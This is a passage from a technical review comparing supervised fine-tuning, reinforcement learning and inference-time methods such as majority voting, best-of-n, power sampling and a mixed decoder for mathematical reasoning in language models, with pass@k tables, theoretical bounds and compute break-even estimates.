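Muennighoff and colleagues found that a majority vote over up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was less accurate than s1-32B. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew up to 256 answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tried voting, self-scored best-of-n, repeated revision and several other methods. None was as accurate as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same Llama model on solutions from its reasoning model R1.

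Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the level at which the untuned model got stuck a "reasoning floor" and say that no amount of inference computation can raise a model above it. Their evidence is narrower than this claim because they used no trained reward model. The program had to rely on agreement among answers or on the language model's judgement of its own work, and they acknowledge that a reward model might narrow the gap. They also credit reinforcement learning for the tuned model's advantage, but only its teacher was trained that way, and the tuned model itself learned by SFT.

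When the tuned model's reasoning was cut short and it had to answer at once, its accuracy fell with the severity of the cut, to about the level of untuned models. The training therefore seems to have helped mainly by getting the model to produce long reasoning traces. When the budget was very small, an untuned model with a simple inference-time method was one of the efficient choices.

Wang, Cai and colleagues found the opposite with smaller models when they compared SFT with a majority vote and with ∇-Reasoner, their own gradient-based method. ∇-Reasoner keeps a changed token only if the rewritten answer gets a higher reward. Both inference-time methods had a budget of eight samples, while the SFT models wrote one answer.

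| Starting model and test | One greedy answer (%) | Majority vote, 8 answers (%) | ∇-Reasoner, up to 8 answers (%) | SFT, one answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 43.8 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 33.0 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 40.6 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 19.3 | 25.7 | 28.9 | 20.2 |

On MATH-500, voting beats SFT by 8.2 points for Llama, or about 2.6 standard errors, and by 4 points for Qwen, which could be noise. But voting could also have been applied to the SFT models. Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting over 16 traces, or searching over steps with a process reward model, improved s1-32B further.

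Differences in the training examples probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. SFT added only 6 points to the Llama model's score on MATH-500, whereas s1's traces added nearly 9 to the score of a model that started at 84%. Model size may also matter, since Boizard and colleagues found that traces helped only larger student models. Guidance during generation also fell well short of SFT on 1,000 worked solutions in Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues' tests.

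A weak starting score can exaggerate the benefit of both approaches. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math base models with many fine-tuned versions after a short reinforcement learning step, which for MATH-500 used a single easy problem. Most of the fine-tuned models' advantage disappeared. The step changes the weights, but one easy problem can hardly teach much mathematics, so much of the original gap must have come from familiarity with the kind of task.

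### When theory favours each method

Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2025) compare SFT with best-of-n mathematically in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*. In their simplified setting, an answer is a string of T bits, and the learner must choose from a fixed class of next-token predictors. SFT picks the predictor that makes the fewest mistakes on n correct answers. Best-of-n trains a reward model on n answers from the untuned model, each marked right or wrong, then uses it to choose among fresh samples. The untuned model must answer each question correctly with probability at least α.

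If the class contains a predictor that reproduces the correct answers perfectly, SFT has the advantage. When only the last token is graded, as with a final answer in mathematics, the error rates are at most roughly

SFT: V · log T / n

Best-of-n: V · T · log n / (n · log(1/(1 − α))),

where V measures how flexible the class is. For answers of 1,000 tokens, log T is about 7, while T is 1,000. Somerstep and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't avoid the factor of T in general, however many answers it samples. Intuitively, a worked solution shows the learner every step, while a mark on the last token gives one bit of information about the whole chain. If the whole answer is graded instead, best-of-n also depends only on log T.

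SFT can fail completely when no available model predicts the training solutions perfectly. Take the earlier coat question, whose correct answer is £50. Suppose the training solution has three steps, "1.2 × 0.8 × p = 48", "0.96p = 48" and "£50", and only two models are available. Model A continues correctly when given the first step, but on its own it begins with "the changes cancel" and ends with £48. Model B works backwards, so its first two steps differ from the training solution, but it always ends with £50. The SFT loss counts one mistake for A and two for B, so SFT selects A, which never answers correctly on its own.

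The failure arises because the model reads the teacher's tokens during training and its own tokens afterwards. Best-of-n avoids this, because its reward model learns from answers that the untuned model really writes. With N samples and a reward model that misjudges a share κ of those answers, its error is at most

2Nκ + (1 − α)^N.

If the untuned model is right one time in ten and the reward model is wrong once in 1,000 answers, 38 samples guarantee an accuracy of about 91%. If the reward model is wrong once in 100 answers, the best guaranteed accuracy is about 50%, with 16 samples.

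Best-of-n can also learn faster when the training solutions vary in their wording. The SFT loss weights every token equally, so irrelevant variation can hide the few tokens that determine the result. In the worst case, the number of examples SFT needs grows in proportion to T, while the number best-of-n needs does not.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that SFT suits models flexible enough to fit the training solutions exactly, and that its advantage should grow as models improve and answers get longer. This agrees with the results for s1 and the 70B Llama model. But the theory assumes that both methods get the same number of examples, although a correct worked solution is usually harder to obtain than a mark on a sampled answer. Most of its results also treat the correct answer as a single fixed string. The theory was prompted by a 2021 experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues found that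 best-of-n overtook SFT on GSM8K as the number of training problems grew. That experiment didn't fully separate the two methods, because they had briefly fine-tuned the model that supplied the samples.

### Why fine-tuning can make extra samples less useful

SFT and sampling can also be combined, but training that improves a single answer may reduce the benefit of sampling many answers. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems to give the final answer without any working. They tested it after each epoch, or pass through the data.

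| Epochs | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Pass@4,000 (approx.) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

On a single problem, a model with a higher pass@1 also has a higher pass@N, because pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of a correct answer. The order can reverse only when scores are averaged over at least two problems. Suppose one model always solves the first problem and never solves the second, while another solves each of them 10% of the time. The first model has a pass@1 of 50% and the second has 10%. The first model's score stays at 50% however many answers it gives, while the second model's score passes 50% at seven samples and reaches 99.9% at 64.

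As fine-tuning lowered the loss by raising the probability of the training answers, the Llama model became just as confident on new problems, where its most probable answer was often wrong. Chen and colleagues confirmed that its confidence in its greedy answers rose with each epoch, and that only a small share of its most confident answers were correct. Training on easy problems did the most harm. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest level of MATH was already reducing the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts.

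The effect is much weaker for worked solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on full solutions, pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% after three epochs, then fell to 60.9%, a drop of about one standard error. The large decline in the table is probably partly due to guessing. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a model that makes thousands of varied guesses will often hit the right one without solving the problem.

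### Training for a chosen number of samples

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train for the quantity that matters at inference. If the program will draw N answers and can recognise a correct one, the loss should be −log(1 − (1 − p)^N) instead of −log p. The new gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

w = N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With N = 64, the weight w is 0.97 for a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, 0.72 for once in 100, and 0.008 for once in 10. Problems that 64 samples would nearly always solve therefore have little effect on training. After five epochs on worked solutions, an approximate version of this loss raised pass@64 from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%.

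In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) extend the idea to other ways of using the samples. They write the final chance of success, P, as a function of p, and multiply the ordinary gradient by (p/P) · dP/dp. For pass@N, this gives the same weight as before. For a majority vote, they treat success as the correct result appearing at least k times among N answers. A problem then gets little weight once the correct result would reliably win. For example, if the correct result has a probability of 35% and no wrong result has more than 10%, raising that 35% further barely improves the chance of winning the vote.

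They tested both versions on Mistral-7B-Instruct and MATH, after two epochs of ordinary SFT. Training the model for use with 64 samples raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6%, a gain of about two and a half standard errors, but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. This model, too, gave direct answers without working. For majority voting, they trained on worked solutions instead, and the gains were small. The model trained for 16 votes scored 25.9% with 16 votes, compared with 23.6% for ordinary SFT, a difference of less than one standard error. Applying the same reweighting to reinforcement learning raised accuracy with 16 votes from 19.2% to 23.0%, which is also too small a gain to distinguish from noise.

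Formal proofs suit this kind of training because a proof checker can identify any correct sample. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs for the checker Lean, using a version of their loss that controls how many different next steps the model explores. No single setting improved the success rate on theorems from Lean's mathematics library by more than a percentage point. But five models trained with different settings, including one trained with ordinary SFT, together proved 62.2% of the theorems, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary SFT model given the same total number of attempts.

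## What does reinforcement learning add that inference-time methods miss?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and sampling many answers can recover part of that gain. The rest comes from rare choices that the base model's probabilities don't favour. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) took about one token in 25 from an RL-tuned model and the rest from the base model. This recovered 90.5% of the RL-tuned model's advantage on 120 AIME problems. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on the same kind of problem.

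### The case for sharpening

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions or only makes its existing ones more likely, an effect called sharpening. They usually test this with pass@k at a large k. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already 92%. Training that raises the 1% to 60% helps a user who wants one answer a lot, but hardly changes pass@256. If training adds solutions that the base model would not find, the RL-tuned model should stay ahead even when k is large.

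In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-tuned versions on six mathematics tests, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL-tuned models scored higher when few answers were drawn, but the base models overtook them on every test once the number of answers reached the tens or hundreds.

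They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
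| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, pass@1 had made most of its gain by step 150, while pass@256 was still level with the base model's. By step 450, pass@256 had fallen by about 43 problems, a little over two standard errors. The drop therefore came mainly from training past step 150.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-tuned model solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others. Few of the base model's successes seem to have been lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They also report that the RL-tuned model writes the kind of answers that the base model tends to write, but they checked only two problems.

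By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with supervised fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model at every k. This fits the earlier point that a teacher's solutions can contain steps the student would almost never sample.

Later measurements mostly agree with Yue and colleagues. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14B Qwen model's average pass@1 on six tests from 37.7% to 54.6% but left its pass@64 unchanged at 77.4%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B model, using greedy decoding, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

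### Does pass@k measure the right thing?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. They counted a right answer only if an 8B reasoning model also judged the chain of thought correct. By this measure, an RL-tuned 32B model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

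They also prove that GRPO favours valid reasoning even though it rewards only the final result. Let α be the chance that valid reasoning reaches the right result, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and c the share of answers with valid reasoning. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. Valid reasoning scores (1 − c)(α − β) above this average, and faulty reasoning scores c(α − β) below it. GRPO reinforces answers that score above the average, so valid reasoning becomes more likely whenever α > β. Sharpening would have the same effect, so the proof doesn't settle whether the reasoning is new. The measurements are stronger evidence, but they depend on the judge, and Yue and colleagues found few lucky guesses when they checked smaller models by hand.

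Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but argue that this doesn't rule out new abilities. In training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can therefore barely raise pass@256, but it still makes the answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

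When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO normally learns nothing from such problems, because it compares each answer with the group's average and all eight have the same reward. Chen and colleagues instead penalised every wrong answer. Their full method reached a pass@256 of 63.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. The lead over the base model is three problems out of 30, and on the other three tests the method was within half a percentage point of the base model. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also reports that learning from wrong answers gave a lead over the base model that grew with the number of attempts, while GRPO fell behind the base model at 512 attempts. Reinforcement learning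 evidently doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but the evidence that it widens that range in mathematics is weaker.

Cai, Fang and colleagues report a larger gain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Their method raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226.

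This method also uses a teacher's solutions, so it isn't reinforcement learning alone. The starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the same model that Wen and colleagues used to judge solutions, scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one answer per problem. Many of the failures may have been unfinished or badly formatted answers. In addition, the published scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 53 unsolved problems, not the 86 reported.

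Chance affects all such counts. A model that solves a problem on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It then has a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256 attempts, without any further training.

### Problems that the starting model never solves

The clearest evidence of new ability comes from invented puzzles. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Solutions had to be written in a programming language invented for the study, so no model could have seen one in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts at one family of test puzzles (128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles), which puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

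Ordinary GRPO made no progress because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved the whole family. The same method failed on a harder family. On another task, simulating bouncing balls, the trained model could combine skills it had practised separately but scored near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

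*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a similar result for mazes shown as images. The original model never solved a maze with two turns in up to 512 attempts, while the RL-tuned model solved about 10% of these mazes.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small gains in the reliability of each step multiply. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so in any practical test it would appear unable to solve it. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Training can therefore bring a problem within the model's reach without teaching it any new step.

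### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues looked for the decisions that produce the gain from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning, and tested the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Each model wrote 16 answers per problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then changed how the base model writes to see which changes would reproduce the gain.

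The table includes power sampling, which favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability, and the paper's mixed decoder, which takes tokens from the RL-tuned model. Plain sampling uses a temperature of 0.6.

| Test and base model | Greedy (%) | Plain sampling (%) | Power sampling (%) | Mixed decoder (%) | RL-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 84.4 |
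| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 by making correct answers more consistent, but it did not extend them to more problems. With eight answers per problem, the 4B model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once using power sampling and 408 using plain sampling.

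On AIME, power sampling beat plain sampling in only one of the four comparisons, and there it merely matched greedy decoding. It also raised the share of answers with no final result from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a sampler that favours likely text may well accept it. The test could understate what the method can do, because Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block. If the blocks divide 8,192 tokens evenly, each is 512 tokens long instead of Karan and Du's 192, so the same number of rewrites covered much more text.

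The mixed decoder runs the base model and the RL-tuned model together. At each step, it uses the RL-tuned model's most likely token if that differs from the base model's, and otherwise samples from the base model as usual. It used the RL-tuned model's choice for about 4% of tokens and reached a pass@1 of 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain across the three model pairs.

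This high recovery is less surprising than it sounds, because if the program always took the top choice where the models agree, instead of sampling, it would write exactly what the RL-tuned model writes under greedy decoding. How seldom the two models disagree is more informative. Ouyang and colleagues' 32B models showed much the same pattern, agreeing on about 95% of tokens.

A few tokens from the RL-tuned model can still change the rest of an answer. The mixed decoder's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-tuned model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. One AIME problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions fall into two families, with 51 and 67 pairs. In one answer, after the mixed decoder had added these to get 118, the base model's top choice was to start a new section, but the RL-tuned model's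 was "Wait". The mixed decoder then checked for overlap, found that (0, 0) belonged to both families, and corrected the total to 117. Most of that check's text came from the base model, which had failed the problem in all 16 of its own attempts.

### The opening word and the later choices

All of the mixed decoder's answers began with "Alright", the RL-tuned model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this word contributes by starting the base model's answers with it and letting the model write the rest alone. They also tested rules for inserting "Wait" and "Re" (the start of words such as "Re-examining").

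| Change to Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME, pass@1 (%) | AIME, pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.6 | 35.0 |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's top choice where the models disagree | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Mixed decoder | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Force "Wait" at set places | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Force "Re" at set places | 4.3 | 10.8 |
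| Make "Re" more likely (the better of two settings) | 8.5 | 24.2 |

The word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. That figure is uncertain, because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated runs, and the longer opening "Alright, I" recovered only half as much. Part of the effect may also come from formatting. In 43% of answers, "Alright" replaced the word "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat template instead of starting on the problem.

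The later tokens borrowed from the RL-tuned model added another 5.2 points, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.6. Using the base model's top choice at the same positions added only 1.5 points. So most of the benefit comes from the RL-tuned model's particular choices rather than from sampling less randomly.

Fixed rules for inserting "Wait" did not reproduce the RL-tuned model's choices. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. Another inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five likeliest tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL-tuned model does well while writing "Wait" about six times per answer, so the number of pauses doesn't explain these failures. In s1, adding "Wait" helped slightly, but that model had already learned from long reasoning traces.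 Words like "Wait" are also a small part of what the RL-tuned model changes. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

The base model's uncertainty is a fairly good indicator of where reinforcement learning has changed its predictions. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where the base and trained models' probabilities differed most. When a marked position was paired at random with an unmarked one, the base model was less certain at the marked position about 95% of the time. But rewriting the text at such positions with power sampling did not help, so choosing the right token there still required the trained model. A smaller tuned guide can supply some of these choices, as in the earlier guidance experiments, but it also has to learn them through training.

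### More attempts and votes

Zhang and colleagues also drew hundreds of answers per problem to see whether the mixed decoder keeps the base model's variety.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Pass@128 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL-tuned | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed decoder | 19.0 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
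| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-tuned | 28.3 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed decoder | 27.2 | 51.7 | 64.2 | 72.5 |

The base models again caught up with the RL-tuned ones at 256 attempts. For the 4B model, the mixed decoder's 6.1-point lead over the RL-tuned model is statistically significant, but its 5.9-point lead over the base model falls just short of significance. A mix of whole answers, 92% from the RL-tuned model and 8% from the base model, scored only 61.5%, so the mixed decoder's advantage depends on combining the models within each answer. The higher accuracy therefore does not require the loss of variety.

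A user without an answer key can't benefit from pass@256 directly, but can take a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues also report majority votes over 16 answers. Across all years, the base model's votes were right on 20 of the 120 problems, the mixed decoder's on 29 and the RL-tuned model's on 31. Voting raised the base model's score to 16.7%, which closed about 70% of the gap to the RL-tuned model's single-answer score. This simple method did far better than power sampling. But voting also raised the RL-tuned model's score, to 25.8%, so it stayed clearly ahead of the base model.

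These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues tested the opening word and the insertion rules only on the 4B model. The 8,192-token limit also affects the comparison. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that a score under a token limit mixes finishing in time with answering correctly and solving new problems. It counts a problem as newly solved only if the base model finished eight answers and got them all wrong, and finds that newly solved problems are rare. During Zhang and colleagues' training run, the share of answers without a valid final result fell from 40.8% to 2.7%, so reinforcement learning partly taught the model to finish. A higher limit might help power sampling, which left many answers incomplete, but it might also help the RL-tuned model, whose answers were already long.

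The mixed decoder runs both models at every token, so it takes more computation than the RL-tuned model alone. It also requires that the RL-tuned model already exist. Zhang and colleagues offer it only as a way to find out where the gain comes from.

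## When does inference-time alignment cost less than training?

Training takes the same amount of compute however many questions the model later answers, while an inference-time method uses extra compute on every question. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, TPO uses more total compute than training their DPO model after about 8,000 questions. A busy service could receive that many in a day, but a researcher with a few hundred problems would use less compute with TPO.

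### The break-even point

Let T be the cost of training, c the cost of answering one question with the inference-time method, and c₀ the cost of an ordinary answer from the tuned model. For Q questions, the tuned model costs T + Qc₀ in total and the inference-time method costs Qc. The two are equal when

Q = T / (c − c₀).

Researchers usually measure compute in FLOPs, the number of additions and multiplications a computer performs. One PFLOP is 10¹⁵ of them. Li and colleagues estimate that training their 70B DPO model on 64,000 examples took 72,840 PFLOPs and that TPO takes 9.3 PFLOPs per question. They describe the second figure as less than 0.01% of the first, but it is 0.013%. That percentage also counts only one question, while a trained model can answer any number. TPO would use as much compute as the training did after about 7,800 questions (72,840 ÷ 9.3), which is a more useful comparison.

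The tuned model also uses compute to answer each question, so we should subtract that amount from TPO's 9.3 PFLOPs. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 0.57 PFLOPs for an answer of 4,096 tokens, the limit Li and colleagues assume. Dividing their total by TPO's 15 answers gives slightly more, 0.62 PFLOPs each, probably because the total includes the attention calculations. Subtracting 0.62 moves the break-even point to about 8,400 questions.

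Mo and colleagues report that TSAN uses 11.78 PFLOPs per question, which is exactly 19 answers at 0.62 PFLOPs each. TSAN's total compute therefore matches that of the same DPO model sooner, at about 6,500 questions.

Both published totals seem to count only the answers, not the calls that generate criticism, instructions and, in TSAN, the analysis. If the outputs of those calls ran to full length, they would raise TPO's total to 11.8 PFLOPs and TSAN's to 17.4. The training figure omits a larger amount, the compute used to generate the DPO data. Li and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt, and generating 320,000 answers of 2,048 tokens would take about 92,000 PFLOPs, more than the training itself.

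| What the calculation includes | Break-even, TPO (questions) | Break-even, TSAN (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures only | 7,800 | 6,200 |
| Ordinary answer subtracted | 8,400 | 6,500 |
| Sampling of the DPO data added | 19,000 | 14,700 |
| Criticism and other calls added too | 14,700 | 9,800 |

Training may have used even more compute. The figure of 72,840 is roughly what 64,000 texts of 2,048 tokens would require, but DPO processes two answers to each prompt. If both were that long, TPO's 19,000 would rise to about 27,000.

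All these estimates use maximum lengths. The break-even point stays the same if real answers are shorter by the same proportion in training and in use, but it rises if only the answers in use are shorter. A 600-token solution takes about a seventh as much compute as a 4,096-token one, so TPO could answer about seven times as many questions with the same total compute.

The formula also assumes that both methods are equally accurate, but this DPO model scored 7.8 points below TPO on MATH-500. The DPO model costs less after 8,400 questions, but that is little use to someone who needs TPO's extra accuracy. Better preference data might close the accuracy gap.

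The same calculation can be done in money. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) compares a fine-tuned local model with GPT-4o, used through an online service, for extracting information from radiology reports. Building the local model cost about $6, but each report then cost $0.00016 instead of the $0.0024 for GPT-4o, so the savings cover the initial cost after about 2,700 reports. The study doesn't involve an inference-time alignment method, but it shows how few uses can be enough to recover the cost of training when the model is small and the training run is short.

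### QAlign and power sampling

The training baseline for QAlign is the Tülu 3 8B DPO model. Faria and Smith estimate that training it on 271,000 preference pairs took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 17,500 PFLOPs. Their GSM8K results imply that an 8B model uses about 3.6 × 10¹² FLOPs per sample, so 1,024 samples take about 3.7 PFLOPs. QAlign's total is similar, because its reward model adds roughly as much compute as its partial rewrites save.

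QAlign uses 3.7 PFLOPs per question, so after about 4,700 questions it has used more compute than DPO training. With 600-token solutions, which are more typical of competition problems, this happens after about 1,800 questions.

These figures assume that the DPO model gives one answer per question. In the comparison where QAlign roughly matched DPO in mathematics, the DPO model took a vote over 1,024 answers, which used about as much computation per question as QAlign. This makes c − c₀ close to zero, so the savings per question never offset the computation used in training. But the DPO model's vote stopped improving earlier, so a user could sample fewer answers. If 64 were enough, the break-even point would be about 5,000 questions.

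Power sampling becomes much more expensive as answers get longer. Karan and Du estimate that it generates

(number of rewrites per block × answer length) / (4 × block length)

times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With ten rewrites, 192-token blocks and an average answer of 679 tokens, this is 8.84. At their limit of 3,072 tokens, it is 40. Doubling the length of an answer doubles this multiplier and therefore quadruples the total number of tokens.

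The formula is an approximation that leaves out the first draft of each block. A fuller version by Azizi and colleagues gives a multiplier of about 12 for a 679-token answer.

Karan and Du calculate that power sampling takes about as much compute as one epoch of GRPO with eight attempts per problem, if both use the same number of problems. They add that GRPO typically uses 16 attempts and a larger set of problems.

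One epoch on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 16 attempts each, produces 120,000 answers. Power sampling uses 8.84 times the normal number of tokens, so it would generate as much extra text after about 15,000 questions. But Karan and Du's comparison covers only generation. Updating the weights takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for generating it, so a full epoch takes about four times as much compute as generation alone. That raises the break-even point to about 61,000 questions, and every further epoch adds the same number.

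### What FLOPs leave out

Two methods that use the same number of FLOPs can take very different amounts of time to answer. A computer can generate 15 independent answers in parallel, but TPO has to finish its criticism before it can generate its instructions. The table counts the texts that have to be generated one after another, assuming that everything else runs in parallel.

| Method | Answers per question | Texts written in sequence |
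|---|---|---|
| Best-of-15 | 15 | 1 |
| TPO, two rounds | 15 | 7 |
| TSAN, three rounds | 19 | 16 |
| QAlign | 1,024 | about 1,024, each half an answer on average |

If all texts are the same length, TPO takes about seven times as long as best-of-15 with the same number of answers. Faria and Smith acknowledge that QAlign's extra delay remains however much computing power is available.

Azizi and colleagues found that running time does not always rise in proportion to computation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the original power sampler took 18.2 times as long as ordinary sampling. Power-SMC generated 64 answers at once and took only 1.46 times as long, despite needing far more FLOPs. Across four models and four tests, the original sampler took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Power-SMC took 0.8 to 3.1 times as long.

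They used general-purpose software, and a faster system would change the exact ratios. However, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also reports that the original sampler was considerably slower than ordinary sampling with vLLM, a program built for fast generation. Azizi and colleagues calculate that, with ten rewrites per block, even a version that rewrote only the latest block would generate at least six times as much text as ordinary sampling.

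Power-SMC's short waiting time depends on spare capacity. A processor generating a single answer is mostly idle, so it can generate 63 more at the same time with little delay. On a server busy with other users' questions, those 63 answers would displace other work, and FLOPs would again be a better guide to cost than waiting time.

*Sleep-time Compute* (2025) estimates that inference can cost roughly ten times as much when it is optimised for a quick response. Training can instead run whenever processors are cheap. If every token generated for a waiting user costs ten times as much, TPO's break-even point falls from 8,400 questions to about 840.

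Inference-time alignment can also require extra memory. An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 16 GB at the usual two bytes per weight, which is a small addition to a 70B model's 140 GB but doubles the requirement for an 8B model. Power-SMC generates answers in parallel, but answers copied from the same beginning can share stored data, which limits the extra memory. Its peak on MATH-500 was 18.4 GB for a 7B model, compared with 15.5 GB for ordinary sampling. Training needs much more, commonly about 16 bytes per weight with a standard optimiser, or 1.1 TB for a 70B model. Someone without access to that much memory can't train all the weights in the usual way, even if the break-even calculation favours training.

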